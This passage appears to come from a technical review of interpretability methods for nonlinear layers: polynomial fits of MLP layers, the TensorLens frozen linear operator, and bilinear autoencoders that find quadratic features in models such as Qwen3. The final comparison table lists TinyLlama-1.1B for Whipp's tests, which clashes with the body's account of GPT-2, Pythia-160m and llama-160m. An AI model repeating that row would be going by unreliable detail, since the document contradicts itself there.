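Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They modelled the images as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each digit. They could not compute an exact fit because 784 pixels have 307,720 pairwise products, and the covariance matrix of those products has about 95 billion entries. Instead, they started with the fit given by the simple formula for independent inputs and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

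The quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, but much of this accuracy may come from the shape of ReLU and the choice of inputs, not from any simple structure the network learned. On Gaussian inputs, a quadratic explains 96.7% of the variance in the output of a single ReLU unit without a bias. For a layer of many units, the fit can be better or worse than this, depending on which parts cancel. Belrose and Rigg also measured the fit on samples from the mixture, not on real images, although they note that people find such samples hard to tell from real digits.

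The linear fit became much worse between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, while the quadratic fit barely worsened. During this period, the network seems to have learned mostly quadratic functions of the pixels.

Belrose and Rigg took the SVD of the linear fit's coefficients, which has ten components, and removed the corresponding directions from every test image. Removing four of them reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it to little better than chance, although people could still read the images. This is good causal evidence that the linear part of the approximation captures something the network uses, but it doesn't test the eigenvectors of the quadratic part.

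#### Layers in real transformers

Belrose and Rigg left transformers to future work. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) ran a related test on all 36 MLP layers of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, using recorded activations instead of a Gaussian. The best linear map explained between 22% and 99.6% of the variance in a layer's output, with large jumps between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and GELU function, yet the linear map explained 95% of the variance in GPT-2's second MLP layer and 45% in Pythia's. How close a layer is to linear therefore depends more on training than on the choice of nonlinearity.

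Whipp then added a small bilinear term to the linear map. The added term usually explained less than another 1% of the variance, and at most another 13%. The layers furthest from linear didn't benefit more than the others, and SwiGLU layers, which multiply explicitly, didn't consistently benefit more than GELU layers.

This result is discouraging for polynomial fits but doesn't rule them out. Whipp's bilinear term had rank 16, while each layer has 3,072 hidden units, so the test would miss a quadratic function spread over hundreds of directions. Whipp concludes that the remaining computation is either higher-order or distributed, and a full quadratic fit would help distinguish the two.

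Variance can also be a misleading measure for these layers. In an early GPT-2 layer, one output had about 100 times the variance of a typical one, so a fit can score well by getting only a few outputs right. Whipp therefore also tested the linear maps inside the models. Replacing the second MLP layer with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia.

#### Unusual inputs and several layers

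A polynomial fit can be very inaccurate on inputs that are rare under the assumed distribution, because these inputs hardly affect the average error. At $s = 10$, the fit in the table is more than twice the correct value. The polynomial could therefore miss a backdoor, as could a version of tensor similarity fitted to ordinary data.

Stacking fitted layers compounds their errors. Suppose three layers each apply swish to a single number, and we replace each with the Gaussian fit. The error stays below 0.03 if we start from 1, but if we start from 10, the fits give 23, then 101, then about 1,830, while the correct value stays close to 10 after each layer. The distribution also changes, because the output of a nonlinear layer is not Gaussian even if its input is. The degree of the combined polynomial doubles with every layer, as in a stack of bilinear layers. Tensor similarity would still work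 on such a stack, but it would compare the approximations rather than the original networks.

### A linear operator for one input

*TensorLens* takes the step that makes path expansion work, fixing the attention weights, and extends it to every nonlinear part of a transformer. The model runs once on a text of $n$ tokens, and the method records certain numbers along the way:

1. **Attention weights.** With the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ fixed, each head's output is a weighted sum of linear functions of the tokens.
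2. **Activation ratios.** We can write any activation as $\phi(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{z} \cdot z$. With the ratio fixed, the function only multiplies $z$ by a constant. For swish, the ratio is $1/(1+e^{-z})$.
3. **Normalisation factors.** With the size of each vector fixed, normalisation is also a multiplication by constants.

Every layer is now linear. If we join the $n$ token vectors into one list of $nd$ numbers, a layer becomes an $nd \times nd$ matrix, and multiplying these matrices gives a single matrix for the whole transformer. *TensorLens* presents it as a fourth-order tensor $T$ of size $n \times d \times n \times d$:

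$$\text{output}_{ik} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{m=1}^{d} T_{ikjm}\, X_{jm} .$$

Here $X_{jm}$ is entry $m$ of the embedding of token $j$, and $T_{ikjm}$ is its weight in entry $k$ of the output at position $i$. Models with biases also have a constant term. An attention matrix has one number for each pair of tokens, whereas $T$ has a $d \times d$ matrix for each pair, because MLP layers mix the entries of a vector.

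For 128 tokens with 2,048 numbers each, as in Pythia-1B, the full tensor has 69 billion entries. The researchers therefore computed only the part for one output position, which has 537 million.

#### Why this doesn't describe the weights

Unlike the tensor $B$ of a bilinear layer, $T$ changes with the input text, because it combines the weights with numbers frozen from one run. We therefore have to run the model before we can compute $T$.

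$T$ is also unreliable for inputs close to the original. The SwiGLU unit from the start of this report, with rows $l = (1,-2)$ and $r = (1,1)$, outputs 2.92 at $x = (3,1)$. Freezing the swish factor gives the linear function $0.73(x_1 + x_2)$, which also equals 2.92 at that point. When $x_1$ rises from 3 to 3.1, the real output rises by 0.46 but the frozen one rises by only 0.07, because the frozen version leaves out the change in the gate. An ordinary derivative predicts such small changes well but doesn't generally reproduce the output itself.

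*TensorLens* includes a bound on the error at a nearby input $X + \varepsilon$:

$$\|T\,(X+\varepsilon) - F(X+\varepsilon)\| \le \|T\|\,\|\varepsilon\| + \|F(X+\varepsilon) - F(X)\| ,$$

where $F$ is the transformer. But this inequality holds for any linear map that gives the right output at $X$. It allows an error even larger than the change in output that we wanted to predict, so it offers little assurance that $T$ describes the model's behaviour around $X$.

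There is a choice in what to freeze, too. In the example, we could let the input to swish vary and freeze its ratio and the other factor instead:

| What we freeze | Linear function | Contribution of $x_1 = 3$ | Contribution of $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swish factor | $0.73\,(x_1 + x_2)$ | 2.19 | 0.73 |
| The ratio and the other factor | $2.92\,(x_1 - 2x_2)$ | 8.77 | −5.85 |

Both descriptions reproduce the output exactly, but $x_2$ raises the output in one and lowers it in the other. *TensorLens* acknowledges that some of its linear forms, including the one for activations, were chosen for simplicity.

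#### Experiments with frozen transformers

To test whether $T$ identifies important tokens, the researchers reduced each $d \times d$ matrix to one number, masked the highest-scoring tokens first and measured how much the model's final vector changed. On the image model DeiT-Base, their best version scored over 0.82, while eight ways of combining attention matrices all scored below 0.6. On the language model BERT, their best version scored 0.158, and the attention combinations scored below 0.09.

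The advantage mostly disappeared for models that predict the next token, the kind this report is mainly about. On Pythia-1B, the best version only matched a simple average over heads and layers, and on Phi-1.5 the average did better. The researchers suggest that these models depend largely on nearby tokens, which makes the masking test less informative.

In another experiment, they averaged the tensors of three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school". For most relations, the average gave the same answers as Pythia-1B for new subjects more often than an earlier linear method did, although both were close to chance for some, such as the typical age for an occupation. This is the best evidence that $T$ contains something that carries over between inputs. But the comparison was somewhat unfavourable to the earlier method, which is meant for vectors from the middle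 of a model, not input embeddings.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies a similar freezing method to much larger models, up to a compressed version of Llama 3.3 70B. The resulting matrices reproduce the output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision. This confirms that the code works, but it isn't evidence that language models are simple, because algebra guarantees the match apart from rounding. Golden also says the match holds only at the original input, not at nearby ones.

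For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few singular vectors dominated each token's matrix. Many of them corresponded to likely next words such as "most", or to bridges and local geography. The freezing step doesn't force the matrices to have low rank, so this result reflects how the models handle that prompt. It doesn't show which directions will matter for other prompts.

### Quadratic features of the activations

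A bilinear autoencoder avoids the problem of nonlinear layers by not analysing them. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns from recorded activations, so it works with any architecture. Its features, called latents, are quadratic forms instead of directions:

$$z_i = x^\top M_i\, x, \qquad M_i = \sum_h D_{ih}\, l_h r_h^\top .$$

The encoder is thus a bilinear layer, and each $M_i$ is an interaction matrix. A quadratic latent can pick out a curved region, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. For example, if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $(v_1 \cdot x)^2 + (v_2 \cdot x)^2$ is constant on any circle around the origin in the plane they span. One latent of rank 2 can therefore represent a circle of related activations, which an ordinary dictionary would need several directions to cover.

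#### Reconstructing the outer product

The autoencoder doesn't try to rebuild $x$. Its target is the matrix $xx^\top$, which contains every product of two entries of $x$:

$$xx^\top \approx \sum_i z_i M_i .$$

This choice makes each latent linear in $xx^\top$, since the latent is the inner product of $M_i$ with $xx^\top$. Any weighted sum of latents is therefore also a quadratic form in $x$, and its matrix is the same weighted sum of the $M_i$. As in any bilinear layer without biases, $x$ and $-x$ give the same latents.

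With 1,024-dimensional activations, $xx^\top$ has about a million entries for each token, which makes computing the error directly very expensive. Expanding the square avoids this:

$$\Big\| xx^\top - \sum_i z_i M_i \Big\|^2 = |x|^4 - 2\sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\, z_i z_j , \qquad K_{ij} = \langle M_i, M_j \rangle .$$

Replacing a large feature space with inner products in this way is called the kernel trick. We can compute the matrix $K$ from the weights alone, as $D\,[(LL^\top) \odot (RR^\top)]\,D^\top$.

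As a check, let $x = (3,1)$ and take the two latents $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, which equal 9 and 1. The reconstruction contains the diagonal entries of $xx^\top$ but misses the two off-diagonal entries, which are both 3, so the squared error is $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$. The formula gives the same value, $100 - 2 \cdot 82 + 82 = 18$.

Another term in the training loss encourages each latent to respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. It depends only on relative sizes, so shrinking all the latents towards zero doesn't reduce it. With these methods, training one autoencoder on about 8 million tokens took roughly 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

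#### Circles, clusters and cones

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* applied the method to Qwen3-0.6B to look for manifolds, meaning curves or surfaces along which activations vary. The researchers combined latents that interacted strongly, took the three most important eigenvectors and projected activations onto them. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle. These were the most interesting of about 50 candidates. Most candidates represented their concept linearly, though roughly half also showed some nonlinear structure.

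A latent can also combine unrelated things. The researchers showed four latents without hand-picking them, and one responded to "world" and "global" on one side and to "believe" and "think" on the other. Eigenvectors of bilinear layers have the same problem when features rarely occur together.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* makes the grouping part of training. Each latent may combine only a few hidden units, because 99.9% of the entries of $D$ must be zero. The researchers tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B and describe several kinds of shape:

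| Shape | Example |
|---|---|
| Line or cone | A latent for particular years |
| Separate clusters | References to the USA, with a small group for each token of "U.S." |
| Gradual transition | "de" in names, between English "of" and unrelated uses of "de" |
| Opposite signs | "in" before a time and "in" before a place |

Five dimensions were enough to capture most of these latents well. When combinations were unrestricted, most latents had high rank, so the simple shapes appear only if training enforces them. They may therefore not be natural to the model.

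Restricted combinations reconstructed $xx^\top$ better than rank-one latents, and unrestricted combinations did better still. The same order held in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. But each kind of latent includes the simpler kind as a special case, so we would expect this order for any activations. The bilinear autoencoders also often beat a sparse autoencoder with 32 active features per token. This comparison favours the bilinear autoencoders, because their latents have no cutoff and nearly all contribute a little to every token.

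#### Stable subspaces, unstable latents

Because the latents are polynomials, we can compare two autoencoders exactly from their weights. In the 2025 experiments, overall similarity between autoencoders with different random seeds exceeded 99%. In the 2026 experiments, which varied the strength of the sparsity penalty, overall similarity was above 90% for similar settings, but individual latents agreed only 15–50%.

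This may be because the autoencoder is linear in $xx^\top$. Without restrictions on its latents or a sparsity penalty, its best solution would keep the directions in which $xx^\top$ varies most. The data determine the space those directions span but not the axes within it, just as a tensor determines its Tucker subspaces but not their axes. Only the restrictions and the sparsity penalty can single out particular axes, and they did so weakly in these experiments.

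The researchers sometimes describe their analysis as based on weights alone, meaning the weights of the autoencoder, which they trained on the model's activations. Like any dictionary of features, the latents don't show how a layer produced the activations, or whether later layers use the structure they describe. Removing latents and observing the effect on the model would test whether later layers use that structure, but the 2026 paper leaves this to future work. Tracing features from one layer's autoencoder to the next is also still to be done. Both would again require dealing with the swish and softmax in between.

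### How the routes compare

| | Polynomial fit | Linear operator for one input | Bilinear autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Approximate, with the smallest average error for the chosen inputs | Exact apart from rounding, but only at that input | Approximate reconstruction of $xx^\top$ |
| Dependence on data | Needs an assumed distribution or recorded activations | Needs a new run of the model for every input | Needs recorded activations for training |
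| Do layers compose? | In principle, but errors multiply and the degree doubles with each layer | Yes, by matrix multiplication, for that input | Not yet, since each autoencoder covers one point in the model |
| Largest model tried | A one-hidden-layer MNIST network for the full quadratic; TinyLlama-1.1B in Whipp's related tests | Llama 3.3 70B | About 1 billion parameters |
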